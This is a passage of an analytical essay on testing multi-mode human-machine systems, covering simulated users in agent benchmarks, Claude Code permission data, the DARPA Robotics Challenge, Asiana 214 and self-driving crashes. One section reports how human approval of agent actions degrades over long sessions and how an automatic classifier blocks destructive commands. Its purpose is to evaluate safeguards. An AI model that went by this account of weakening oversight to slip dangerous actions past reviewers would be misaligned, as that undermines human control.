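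Results were much better with real users. In 150 sessions with 99 people, every team finished its task, because the people made sure of it. Users preferred the joint result to the autonomous agent's in 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of related-work sections. These margins are large, although people may favour work they helped to produce. The experiment also had no group of people working alone, so it does not show that a team did better than a person working alone.

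How the parties took turns also mattered. Shao and colleagues had 20 professionals try each of two tasks with the same agent, both in the free version and in one where user and agent had to alternate. On each task, 14 of the 20 (70%) preferred the free version, though chance alone would produce a majority that small fairly often. For travel planning, average satisfaction was 3.95 out of 5 in the free version and 3.55 with turns, a statistically significant difference. Testers could not detect such a difference by running the agent unattended.

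### Teams outside the expected range

*A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) examines whether a human-AI team always performs somewhere between the person alone and the machine alone. If it did, testers could measure those two extremes and estimate the modes in between. Singh and Szajnfarber presented the research through the Systems Engineering Research Center, which the US Department of Defense sponsors. They simulated a ground vehicle crossing a minefield. A drone films the road ahead, the human or the AI classifies it as clear or not, and one of them picks the next road. The simulated AI is faster than the simulated human, but its accuracy is less consistent and varies a lot with the terrain.

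Besides human-only and AI-only baselines, they modelled these arrangements:

| Arrangement | How the human and the AI divide the work |
|---|---|
| Human-AI team | Each classifies the terrain that it handles better |
| AI on the loop | The human classifies, and the AI overrides when it disagrees and is clearly more confident |
| AI along the loop | The human can hand a decision to the AI |
| Human along the loop | The AI hands close choices between roads to the human |
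| Human approver | The human reviews the AI's uncertain classifications or its proposed route |
| Human selector | The AI offers several routes and the human picks one |
| Command by veto | The AI picks the road unless the human objects |
| Executive command | The human sets the AI to be cautious or aggressive |

Singh and Szajnfarber varied the map size, terrain, density of explosives and confidence of both parties. They recorded travel time, path length, explosives hit and classification errors. The joint systems' results did not fall between those of the two baselines. The arrangement, the environment and their interaction each had statistically significant effects. Even enlarging the map while keeping the same density of explosives greatly changed how some arrangements compared with others.

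A team could do better or worse than both the human and the AI working alone. If the AI drives better on gravel and the human drives better on grass, dividing the road by terrain beats both. But a human who keeps vetoing good routes can make the vehicle slower than it would be with either one driving alone.

The results show that the middle modes need their own tests, rather than interpolation from the other modes. But they come from simulated people whose behavior was invented, so they don't show which mode would work best with real operators. In one version of the approver arrangement, for example, the simulated human's demands on the AI relax a little after each correct decision and rise by 20% after the vehicle hits an explosive. Real operators may lose trust faster, or not at all. Statistical significance also means less in a simulation than in an experiment with people, because enough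 runs make almost any difference significant.

### What simulated users cost and where they go wrong

Simulated users are tempting because they are cheap. In Barres and colleagues' tests, the average conversation cost about 14.5 cents when GPT-4.1 acted as both the agent and the user. At that price, the 47,920 trials calculated earlier for four fully connected modes would cost about $6,900, and the 74,875 for five modes about $10,900.

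But these trials could not support the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts fail. If the simulated user ruins 6% of conversations, about 180 of 2,995 will fail even with a perfect agent. Testers would have to read every failure to decide whether the agent or the simulated user caused it, and they would still miss the cases where the agent succeeded only because the simulated user made the task too easy.

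Some developers test the simulated user itself. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores how well the simulated user follows its instructions, separately from the agent's performance. This catches simulated users that reveal information too early or forget what they wanted. The score does not measure realism, as the paper makes clear. A simulated customer can follow its script perfectly and still behave unlike real customers.

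Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulated users as customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, keeping the agent the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models that played the customer. Its highest success rate with one of these models was 77.8%, which means it failed about two-fifths less often than with people.

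Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers were too helpful. They gave all the details at once, stayed polite when the agent made mistakes and rarely pushed back. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. The agent appeared to perform worse with models trained to imitate users than with people, apparently because those models could not follow the instructions for their role. When the researchers told one model about the differences they had found, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell.

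Their experiment also casts doubt on τ-bench's test oracle, which marks a task as solved if the company's database ends up in the right state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither the people nor the check is clearly right, since a customer may be happy with a refund that breaks the company's policy, and the check may reject a reasonable solution that its designers did not foresee.

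Tests with simulated users can understate an agent's success rate as well as overstate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 τ-bench shopping tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often an agent had solved them in five runs with a simulated user. They then had people in four countries try the tasks with the same agent. It succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks it had never solved in simulation, but with only 39.0% on tasks it had solved 60% of the time. The first gap is partly an artefact, because an agent that fails a task five times in a row has often been unlucky and would do better in new runs. Bad luck in simulation cannot explain the second gap, because there the agent did worse with people.

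Averages can hide errors of this size. Across the six levels, the simulated success rate averages 50% by construction, and the rate with Americans was 45.2%, about 5 points lower. Within individual levels, the typical difference was about 15 points. This difference was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7), and the agent also succeeded less often with the first group (39.4% against 50.6%). In a separate test on all 115 shopping tasks, the agent's score also depended on the simulator, rising from 67.0% to 75.9% when a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet replaced an older one as the user.

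Testers who choose between modes by simulation alone could easily reject the better one, because the errors simulated users introduce probably differ between modes and so don't cancel out. A simulated user who volunteers every detail hides the weakness of an agent that never asks questions, so the mode with questions looks less useful than it is. In Collaborative Gym, simulated users also made collaboration look less reliable than it was with people, who kept going until the work was finished.

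Simulation is more useful for finding problems than for measuring how often they occur. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose that, while a system is still being designed, its designers list how each exchange between person and machine could fail. In their example, an AI recommends landing sequences that an air traffic controller cannot understand in time. The controller may start to ignore all its advice, or follow the advice without understanding it. Testers could program simulated controllers to do either and observe the results, even without knowing how many real controllers would do the same.

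To measure success rates, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Even the smaller set requires many sessions when a system has many modes. To measure one success rate with people to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, testers need up to 385 independent sessions. Measuring a rate for each of four modes takes up to 1,540 sessions, and including the 12 transitions between them raises the total to as many as 6,160.

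### How people's use of modes changes

Even with perfectly realistic simulated users, testers would need to know how often people choose each mode. Claude Code is one of the few systems with public data on this. In the version that Anthropic studied, the agent asked for permission before each action unless the user had changed the settings. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work that the agent does before it stops or the user steps in.

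Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruption rate per turn can also rise simply because each turn contains more work. In Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 sessions, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the agent took about five actions per prompt from novices and about 12 per prompt from experts. If experienced users resemble those experts, they interrupt more often per turn but slightly less often per action. This is only a rough check, because expertise in a subject is different from practice with a tool. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

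The tasks changed along with the modes. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying and running software rose from 14% to 21%. An operational profile written in October would have been wrong by April, which weakens any evidence pooled using that profile.

People may also use a mode differently from how its designers intended. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is partly justified. To test how carefully people read requests, Anthropic had an outside firm replace one with a clearly dangerous command during a coding exercise. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about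 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic published the result to promote an alternative to manual approval. Still, the decline suggests that short tests would overstate how well approval works as a safeguard in long sessions.

The alternative is a mode in which software reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions on several of its plans, so the mix of modes in use could change within weeks even if users gain no experience. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system can also go back to asking for approval without the user choosing to switch. A user who has not looked at a request for hours then has to start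 judging them just when the agent keeps attempting actions that the software flags as dangerous.

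## Evidence from robot competitions

Teams in the DARPA Robotics Challenge had spent months or years preparing and were competing for prize money, unlike the paid testers in Anthropic's exercise. DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for advanced research, held the contest in three phases from 2013 to 2015 to speed up development of robots that can help after disasters. Each team chose how its operators would work with a distant robot, so the contest is probably the best field evidence for Tate and colleagues' claim that systems designed for mutual support should achieve much more.

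The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) based its entry in the DARPA Robotics Challenge on coactive design. The entry came first or second in all three phases (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017, *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*). People who had developed the method worked on the entry, so most of what follows about how the method helped is their own account.

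### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

The first phase took place entirely in simulation, and 26 teams from eight countries qualified for it. All of them operated the same simulated humanoid robot, Atlas, which had 28 powered joints, a stereo camera and a laser range finder. The robot had to complete three tasks: walk over mud, hills and debris; pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn on a valve; and get into a car, drive it past obstacles and get out again.

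DARPA prepared five versions of each task, with objects in different places, and kept the details secret. Teams had 30 minutes for each version. The connection to the robot had a delay of at least half a second, and DARPA penalised heavy use of data to encourage teams to make their robots more autonomous. These were the top six teams:

| Team | Score (of 60) | Falls | Data score | Time score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
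| IHMC | 52 | 12 | 95 | 13,813 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute | 39 | 12 | 99 | 13,545 |
| MIT | 34 | 20 | 77 | 6,829 |
| TRACLabs | 30 | 19 | 98 | 16,171 |
| NASA JPL and partners | 29 | 22 | 98 | 13,209 |
| TORC and partners | 27 | 25 | 85 | 13,421 |

Higher data and time scores are better. IHMC scored a third more points than the runner-up. According to Johnson and colleagues, the team accepted the data penalty so its operator could stay involved, and the penalty turned out to be small. IHMC's robot fell as often as the runner-up's, which suggests that better balance was not the main reason for the lead.

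### The table for picking up a hose

Designers using coactive design fill in an interdependence analysis table. Johnson and colleagues work through one for the part of the hose task in which the hose is picked up. It compares having the robot perform each subtask while the operator supports it with having the operator perform each subtask while the robot provides support.

The grades are colours. A performer is green if it can do the subtask, yellow if it is not fully reliable, orange if it can do only part, and red if it cannot do it at all. A supporter is red if it cannot help, orange if the performer needs its help, yellow if its help makes success more reliable, and green if its help saves effort. In words, four of the subtasks look like this:

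| Subtask | Robot | Operator | What the designers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the footsteps | Can do it | Can barely help, because of the delay | Worked hard on reliable walking |
| Recognise the hose | Cannot do it | Can do it from the video | Let the operator mark the hose |
| Position the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Supported both |
| Verify the grasp | Cannot do it | Can do it with a suitable view | Built a 3D view that the operator can turn |

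A remote operator can only recognise the hose once the design includes a video feed, so the table has to change with the design. A test plan based on an old version of the table would contain the wrong cases.

The operator marked the hose by dragging a virtual copy of it onto the camera picture. The robot used the copy to plan where to walk and reach. When the robot's estimate of its position drifted, the copy visibly slid away from the real hose and the operator dragged it back. This happened 34 times in the five hose runs.

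Positioning the hand is the only one of the four subtasks with real alternatives:

- The robot reaches for the virtual hose where the operator first placed it.
- The operator corrects the position of the virtual hose, and the robot reaches for it.
- The operator drags a virtual arm into place while software works out the joint angles. The arm turns red if the real one cannot get there.
- The operator sets each joint separately.

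The table therefore gives four routes to a grasp on the first attempt. If the operator checks the grasp and finds it has failed, any of the other three methods can follow, which adds 4 × 3 = 12 routes with a second attempt.

### How a second route rescues a task

The operator used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands and set joints separately for the other 1%. Johnson and colleagues judge that the team would have failed three of the five hose runs without that 1%. If testers had divided their trials according to how often the operator used each method, they would have hardly tested setting joints separately.

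The team's failures also show why the operator needs to be able to intervene. The team first tried to automate grasping and lifting with a script, a recorded sequence of actions that the robot played back. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not detect whether it was holding the hose and the operator could not intervene. The next version paused between steps and displayed the next action, but after any failure the team still had to abandon the script and record a new one. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

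The team ran 50 scripts in the five hose runs, an average of ten per run. Half the scripts ran without intervention. Eight (16%) failed even with the operator's help, and the team recovered from all eight by retrying, adjusting or using a different approach. If scripts fail independently at that rate, a run of ten has only a 17% chance (0.84¹⁰) of avoiding any failure, so most runs would need the team to recover from at least one.

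Eight successful recoveries is still a very small sample. By the zero-failure formula, the recovery method could still fail up to 31% of the time.

A similar rescue occurred in one of the driving runs. The car left the road on a sharp turn and had to back up to avoid a building. The robot failed to select reverse automatically because the jolt had moved it out of position. The operator saw what was wrong and selected reverse another way.

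### The tests that second routes create

Testing each of the four methods from a fresh start and the 12 changes between them makes 16 items, as many as the inspection drone needed for its four modes. But a second attempt at the hose rarely has a fresh start, because the first may have missed the hose, knocked it over or gripped it badly. These three kinds of failure turn the 12 changes into 36 cases, and testers have to set up each failure before they can test the recovery.

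Testers can't work out how often two methods will both fail by testing each separately and multiplying the failure rates. Suppose each method fails 16% of the time. If the failures were independent, both would fail only 2.6% of the time. But both methods may rely on the same virtual hose and fail when it is in the wrong place. If that causes half of each method's failures, both fail about 9% of the time. Setting the joints separately while watching the video would be a better backup because it doesn't depend on the virtual hose.

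Some of IHMC's adjustments did not involve distinct modes. On flat ground the robot walked more or less by itself, and on harder terrain the operator could gradually become more involved without what Johnson and colleagues call "a major mode switch". This is convenient for operators, but testers have to choose which degrees of involvement to test.

The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) prepared for unfamiliar conditions by building its own practice courses. IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) describes one with a larger, heavier hose connector, a lower table and a smaller, stiffer valve. Such practice tests the recovery routes but also trains the operator, and either effect could have contributed to the team's lead.

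### What outside observers found

The second and third phases, the Trials in December 2013 and the Finals in June 2015, used physical robots. The eight tasks at the Finals included driving, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. DARPA again degraded communications, and only three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks, according to The Robot Report. IHMC was one of the three and came second, finishing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds.

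DARPA chose the firm Boston Engineering to lead a group of independent researchers who studied the teams' methods. Eight of the fifteen teams took part at the Trials and 20 of the 23 at the Finals. Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, report that they watched both the robots and the control rooms, divided each task into subtasks, and compared each team's interaction methods with its attempts, times and critical incidents. The researchers classified control methods by how much effort they required from the operator:

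| Level of effort | Arms and hands | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts a prepared action, often with one click | Sets a destination, and the robot plans the steps |
| 2 | Moves the hand, and software works out the joints | Steers by direction or number of steps |
| 3 | Sets each joint | Places each footstep |

In a later account, Boston Engineering (2022) reports little correlation between how much autonomy a team used and how well it performed, even though DARPA had designed the event to favour autonomy. The best teams differed markedly in autonomy but shared methods that let operators think about the task instead of the robot's movements. This fits Johnson and colleagues' objection to levels of automation, but it provides no evidence about robots working alone, because every robot at the Finals operated with some human input.

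Only one comparison of interface techniques was statistically significant. Some operators watched a simulated robot make a movement before the real one made it. Among highly trained teams, those that used these previews were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those that did not. Coactive design would predict this, since a preview, such as IHMC's virtual arm, makes the robot's next action predictable. But the researchers also compared sensor fusion (combining data from several sensors in one picture) and the number of operators, and three independent comparisons have a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. Among the teams with the best overall technique, those that used previews also had more incidents, perhaps because they attempted more.

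Norton and colleagues also conclude that multiple fused displays with adjustable viewpoints improved performance. The evidence for sensor fusion itself is thin because 19 of the 20 teams used it, and any difference between them and the remaining team could have other causes.

The researchers' most impressive result was forecasting each team's score from what they knew about its interface, strategy and training. Their forecasts were within one point 71% of the time, compared with 45% for the teams' own forecasts and an expected 31% for random ones. However, the "technique" rating used in this work included the robot's stability as well as how people interacted with it.

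### Robots that could not fall over

Stability greatly affected how well the robots performed. Some could rest on wheels, tracks or several limbs, so they stayed upright without actively balancing. Boston Engineering found that these robots failed 2% of their attempts at the door task, compared with 20% for the others, and fell in 2% of their attempts at moving around, compared with 10%. The robots that didn't need to balance took four of the top five places.

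The effect of interaction methods is hard to isolate. Teams could cross the rubble by walking over sloping blocks or by pushing through loose debris. Those that walked took 7 minutes 40 seconds on average, with operators placing individual footsteps. Those that pushed through took 4 minutes 47 seconds on average, with operators only steering or setting a destination. The teams whose operators did less were faster, but their robots were also all in a stable position.

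The winning robot, from the South Korean team KAIST, could walk on two legs or drop to its knees and roll. On the second day, it had to change position on the way to the door and took twice as long as IHMC over that stretch, but it then went through the doorway in half IHMC's time. The benefit of the extra configuration outweighed the delay, though the researchers warn that operators have to be good at every configuration they might use.

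IHMC did not have this advantage because its Atlas had to balance on two legs. Its robot was still the only Atlas to complete all eight tasks. IHMC therefore came first among teams using an Atlas both in simulation and at the Finals, which is better evidence for its approach than the overall ranking.

### How much credit coactive design deserves

Even the Atlas teams differed in more than their interaction method. Each team wrote its own software for walking and arm control, and the operators differed in skill and practice. In the virtual phase, each team had only 15 runs, all with the same software and probably the same few operators, so one good walking program could have helped in every run that required walking.

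Rivals had similar ideas. Team ViGIR, which included TORC and came sixth in the virtual phase, wanted its operators to be full team members rather than simple supervisors, according to Goins, Balasubramanian and Conner. ViGIR may have applied the idea less thoroughly than IHMC, but its result shows that the idea is not enough by itself. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented IHMC's tools without their method. They recommend the method because it is repeatable and provides criteria for judging a design. Testing these claims would require several teams to use the method and others to work without it.

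The rules also favoured recovery. In simulation a fall damaged nothing, so a robot could fall 12 times and still win. At the Finals a team lost ten minutes after a fall, and the robot could break. ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that a team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon concentrated on avoiding such failures and scored 14 of 16 points over two days without a fall. When the first failure could kill someone, preventing it is much more important than having a second way to do the task.

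Most operators were developers of the systems they used, and Boston Engineering thought a novice would find many of the interfaces very difficult. Teams at the Finals also knew the size and shape of most objects beforehand, so they could prepare virtual copies. After a real disaster, an operator might have no accurate copy of a bent valve and so be unable to use the methods that depend on one. The virtual phase was more demanding in this respect because DARPA varied the objects and withheld their details.

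Readers should also treat the teams' explanations of their failures with some caution. Li, Liu and colleagues asked teams to report voluntarily how much autonomy they had used and why errors had occurred, and added their own observations from video. Video of a fall rarely shows whether the operator misread the display beforehand.

A direct test would keep the operators, robot and walking software the same and disable the second routes in half of the runs. If this lowered the completion rate from IHMC's 87% to the runner-up's 65%, researchers would need about 60 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. At up to 30 minutes each, the 120 runs would take at most about 60 hours in the simulator, not much longer than the 56 hours over which DARPA held the virtual contest.

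## Accidents and service records of aircraft and cars

The finalists in DARPA's contest operated their robots for a few hours in front of observers. Airliners and cars are in use for millions of hours, long enough for pilots and drivers to encounter combinations of modes and conditions that no test plan included. When one of those combinations leads to an accident, the investigation may reveal whether testers missed the problem or saw it and judged it acceptable.

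### The last minutes of Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from the South Korean airline Asiana hit a seawall at San Francisco International Airport. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes a visual approach in good weather. Pilots on a visual approach judge much of their descent by looking outside. The captain flying the aircraft was still in training on the 777. The captain beside him was on his first flight as an instructor, and a third pilot was observing.

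The crew let the aircraft get too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change, an autopilot mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on a dial. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), citing a presentation by two of the investigators, reports that the pilot had set the dial to 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier, in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb.

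The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, the system that adjusts engine thrust to control speed, into HOLD mode, in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed. He believed the autothrottle would resume controlling speed after his intervention, and that in any case it would "wake up" and add thrust before the aircraft became dangerously slow. The 777 does have a wake-up function, but it does not work in HOLD.

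At 500 feet the aircraft was flying at 137 knots, the correct approach speed, but it was slowing quickly. Its engines were at idle, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of the 700 it needed. The crew noticed at about 200 feet that the aircraft was too slow and too low. According to the slides in NTSB's *Operational Factors*, the instructor called out "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots and added thrust to abandon the landing and climb away (a go-around). By then the aircraft could no longer climb.

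The display highlighted the change to HOLD for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed. The instructor was busy with the flaps when the pilot flying selected flight level change, and the pilot flying did not announce this, although Asiana's procedures required it. Rosenkrans reports that the instructor then missed the low speed for about 17 seconds and the pilot flying for at least 24. Both thought the autothrottle was controlling the speed, so they had less reason to check the speed themselves.

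One more mode change, to the autothrottle's speed-control mode, would probably have prevented the accident. The autothrottle enters this mode when the autopilot and both pilots' flight directors (the steering cues on their displays) are off. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of turning both flight directors off and then turning the instructor's or monitoring pilot's back on, but on this flight the two switches were never off at the same time. If they had been, the autothrottle would have held 137 knots, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The 777's manuals did not mention the practice. A test plan that treats each switch as simply on or off would include "both off" and find that the speed control works, but it would miss the case where one switch goes back on just before the other goes off.

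### What certification had examined

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, already knew about this behaviour from the 787, a later Boeing with the same feature. Aviation Week describes a certification flight in which a manoeuvre to avoid other traffic interrupted flight level change and the autothrottle went into HOLD. An FAA test pilot saw the speed falling and let it fall further, expecting the autothrottle to reactivate, but it didn't. The test pilot had the same mistaken belief as the Asiana captain, but had time to discover the mistake.

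The FAA raised the matter with Boeing, concluded that it was not a safety issue, and had more information about HOLD added to the 787's flight manual. The European regulator, EASA, also questioned the design because the autothrottle gave low-speed protection in other modes but not in this one. It warned that inconsistent automation had contributed strongly to past accidents. Testing had found the problem, but its importance was underestimated.

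Boeing designed the autothrottle not to wake up in HOLD because a wake-up would have changed the mode without the pilots' authorisation, and the autopilot and the autothrottle might both have acted to control the speed. This is a fair objection to an adaptive transition while the autopilot is flying, but it is much weaker for the Asiana approach, where the autopilot was off and could not have conflicted with the autothrottle.

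The service record also seemed reassuring. A retired Boeing test pilot said that the FAA pilot found the issue less critical once he understood that the design had accumulated 210 million flight hours. If none of those hours had produced an accident of this kind, the zero-failure formula would put the rate below about 1 in 70 million hours, with 95% confidence. But that is an average over all flying, most of it far from the ground. Suppose pilots had been in HOLD at low altitude with the engines at idle for one hour in every 100,000. The record would then contain 2,100 relevant hours, and the same formula would show only that the accident rate in those conditions was below about 1 in 700 hours.

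The service record also did not include every near miss. Boeing told the NTSB that it had received no reports of in-service events involving the mode on its other aircraft. Yet an Asiana ground instructor had experienced one and warned his students about it. According to Rosenkrans, the pilot flying on the accident flight had been one of those students. Asiana did not change its manuals or raise the matter with Boeing, so Boeing's files would have had no record of the event.

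After the accident, NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the FAA to convene a special certification review of how the 777's automation controls speed. It also asked for training that shows when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed, and for requirements for alerts suited to each phase of flight. The aircraft had a low-speed alert, but its designers intended it for cruise, when a crew has far more height to recover.

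### How often pilots meet surprises

The confusion behind rare accidents like this is common. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and found that they experienced an average of about three automation surprises a year. An automation surprise is any event in which the automation does something the pilot did not expect, so the figure includes more than mistakes about the mode. Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state. De Boer and Hurts estimate that each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years.

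Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade (2022), in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, asked pilots specifically about mode confusion. The 145 respondents reported an average of 2.01 cases a year, with a margin of 0.40. Less experienced pilots reported more cases, and cases were most common in the final stages of flight. The modes that control climb and descent along a planned route were the most confusing. The true number of cases could be higher, because pilots may forget some and never notice others, such as a minute's mistake about the mode that had no consequences.

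At the Dutch rate, an airline with 1,000 pilots would have 3,000 surprises a year and fewer than 300 undesired aircraft states, with some double counting because two pilots can report the same event. The airline could therefore collect a lot of evidence about mode problems without waiting for a crash.

Experience and training do not give pilots a complete understanding of the automation. Rosenkrans cites a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots said they did not feel comfortable with their understanding of the automatic flight systems until they had flown in regular service for about three months. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which automation behaved unexpectedly. The share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19% to 86% across the events. A tester needs to know which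 few behaviours most pilots get wrong, and an average score for "understanding the automation" would hide them.

Incident databases are larger than these surveys but less useful for estimating rates. In 2013, a working group of the FAA and the aviation industry examined 734 voluntary incident reports, 26 accidents and 20 major incidents. It warned that how often pilots report an event does not show how often it happens in normal flying. A pilot is more likely to report a surprise that took the aircraft past an altitude limit than one that a colleague corrected immediately. The group also had data from trained observers on 9,155 ordinary flights. These data give a better estimate of the true rate because they include uneventful flights, although pilots may behave differently with an observer in the cockpit.

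### Finding the cause of a joint failure

The NTSB named four failings of the Asiana crew as the probable cause, including the "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control". It said that the automation's complexity, and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, contributed to the accident. De Boer and Hurts, however, conclude from their survey that surprises result from complex systems and interfaces rather than errors in pilots' thinking. The two positions are partly compatible, because a pilot can make a mistake that the design has made likely. The NTSB recommended changes to both the design and the training.

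Finding out which part of the joint system to change is more useful to a tester. Sparrow and colleagues divide a machine's decision-making into perception, reasoning and the selection of an action. When people are involved, the fault can also lie in the interface, the people's training or the division of duties. In 2018, Sparrow and colleagues used two kinds of car accident as examples, although the NTSB had not yet finished its investigations.

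An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel. Sparrow and colleagues suggested that the software might have mistaken her for something harmless, misjudged where she was, predicted that she would be out of the way in time, or recognised the danger but left the response to the driver.

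According to the NTSB's final report of November 2019, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict her path. It detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any response to prevent unnecessary emergency braking.

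The safety driver was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or lessen the impact. It also faulted Uber for weak safety procedures, poor supervision of its drivers and a lack of protection against complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two people to one. Fixing only the classification software would still have left one driver monitoring a car that almost never required intervention.

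The other example was a Tesla that hit a stationary fire engine while Autopilot was on. Autopilot steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. Sparrow and colleagues, relying on news reports, gave the speed as 60 mph in two such crashes. The NTSB investigated one of them, which happened in Culver City, California, in January 2018, and the recorded speed at impact was about 31 mph. The Tesla had been following another vehicle, and when that vehicle changed lanes, the Tesla accelerated towards the fire engine. In 2019, the NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance on the system, to a design that allowed him to disengage from driving, and to his use of Autopilot in ways that Tesla had warned against.

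Sparrow and colleagues distinguish problems that designers can fix from trade-offs and from limitations that users have to live with. They use radar as an example. Fast-moving targets are easy to separate from the background, so a radar that misses them has a fault that engineers can fix. With slow targets, a more sensitive setting catches more of them but also raises more false alarms. Some stationary targets may look exactly like their background, and then no setting will help.

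Sparrow and colleagues treat the Tesla crashes as an example of the trade-off between false alarms and missed obstacles. The car's radar produced so many false alarms about stationary objects that the designers had the car ignore such objects, since braking for every false alarm would also be dangerous. This left the driver to watch for stationary objects, but a driver's attention tends to drift when the machine does nearly everything, as the laboratory experiments showed. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that designers have to match the machine's error rates to a role that people can perform reliably. Until the machine can manage alone, the best design will generally give the driver more than the minimum to do.

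### Recordings of the machine and the person

Investigators could describe the Uber failure in such detail because the car had stored the software's successive labels with their times, and a camera inside the car had filmed the driver. They needed the timed labels to distinguish poor perception from a deliberate delay. If they had not had the video, they would have had to rely on the driver's account of where she was looking.

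The following recordings would help to separate the possible causes:

| Possible location of the failure | Example | Recording needed |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The Uber software kept changing its label for Herzberg | Sensor data and the machine's labels, with times |
| Reasoning | The software did not predict that she would cross the car's path | Predicted paths, to compare with actual ones |
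| Choice of action | The software waited a second before responding | Available actions and any rule that blocked or delayed them |
| Interface | The Asiana crew did not notice HOLD | What the display showed and where each person looked |
| Training | The pilot expected a wake-up in HOLD | Training records and an early interview |
| Division of duties | Each Asiana captain thought the other would start the go-around | Commands, speech and the written plan for who does what |

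All of these recordings need a common clock. A two-second offset between the recordings of the human and the machine would hide the one-second delay in the Uber car or the moment between two switches on the 777.

The machine's own record is harder to use than it may appear. Sparrow and colleagues explain that testers have to compare the machine's internal picture of the world with what was actually there. That picture may be nothing like a person's, so someone has to translate it into terms that a tester can check. The testers also have to decide what information the machine needed. If a car confuses a bicycle with a motorcycle, the error does not matter when both labels lead it to brake in time, but it matters a great deal if one of them makes the car discard a path.

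A pilot's beliefs are the hardest part of an accident to reconstruct. A flight recorder can show that the autothrottle went into HOLD, but not that a pilot thought it was still controlling the speed. The Asiana pilots survived, and FlightGlobal reports that the pilot flying told investigators he was "astonished" when the autothrottle did not maintain speed. The FAA's working group noted that the people involved in an accident are often unavailable to explain their intentions, so these usually cannot be reconstructed with much confidence. Eye tracking helps only partly, because a pilot can look straight at a mode label and misunderstand it. In simulator tests, researchers can find out what a pilot believes before an accident happens by pausing the session and asking what the automation will do next.

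### Crash counts without mileage

Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report certain crashes in which driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This window suits systems with several modes because it includes crashes just after the system hands back control or the driver takes over. Counting only crashes with the system on at impact would miss many failed transitions.

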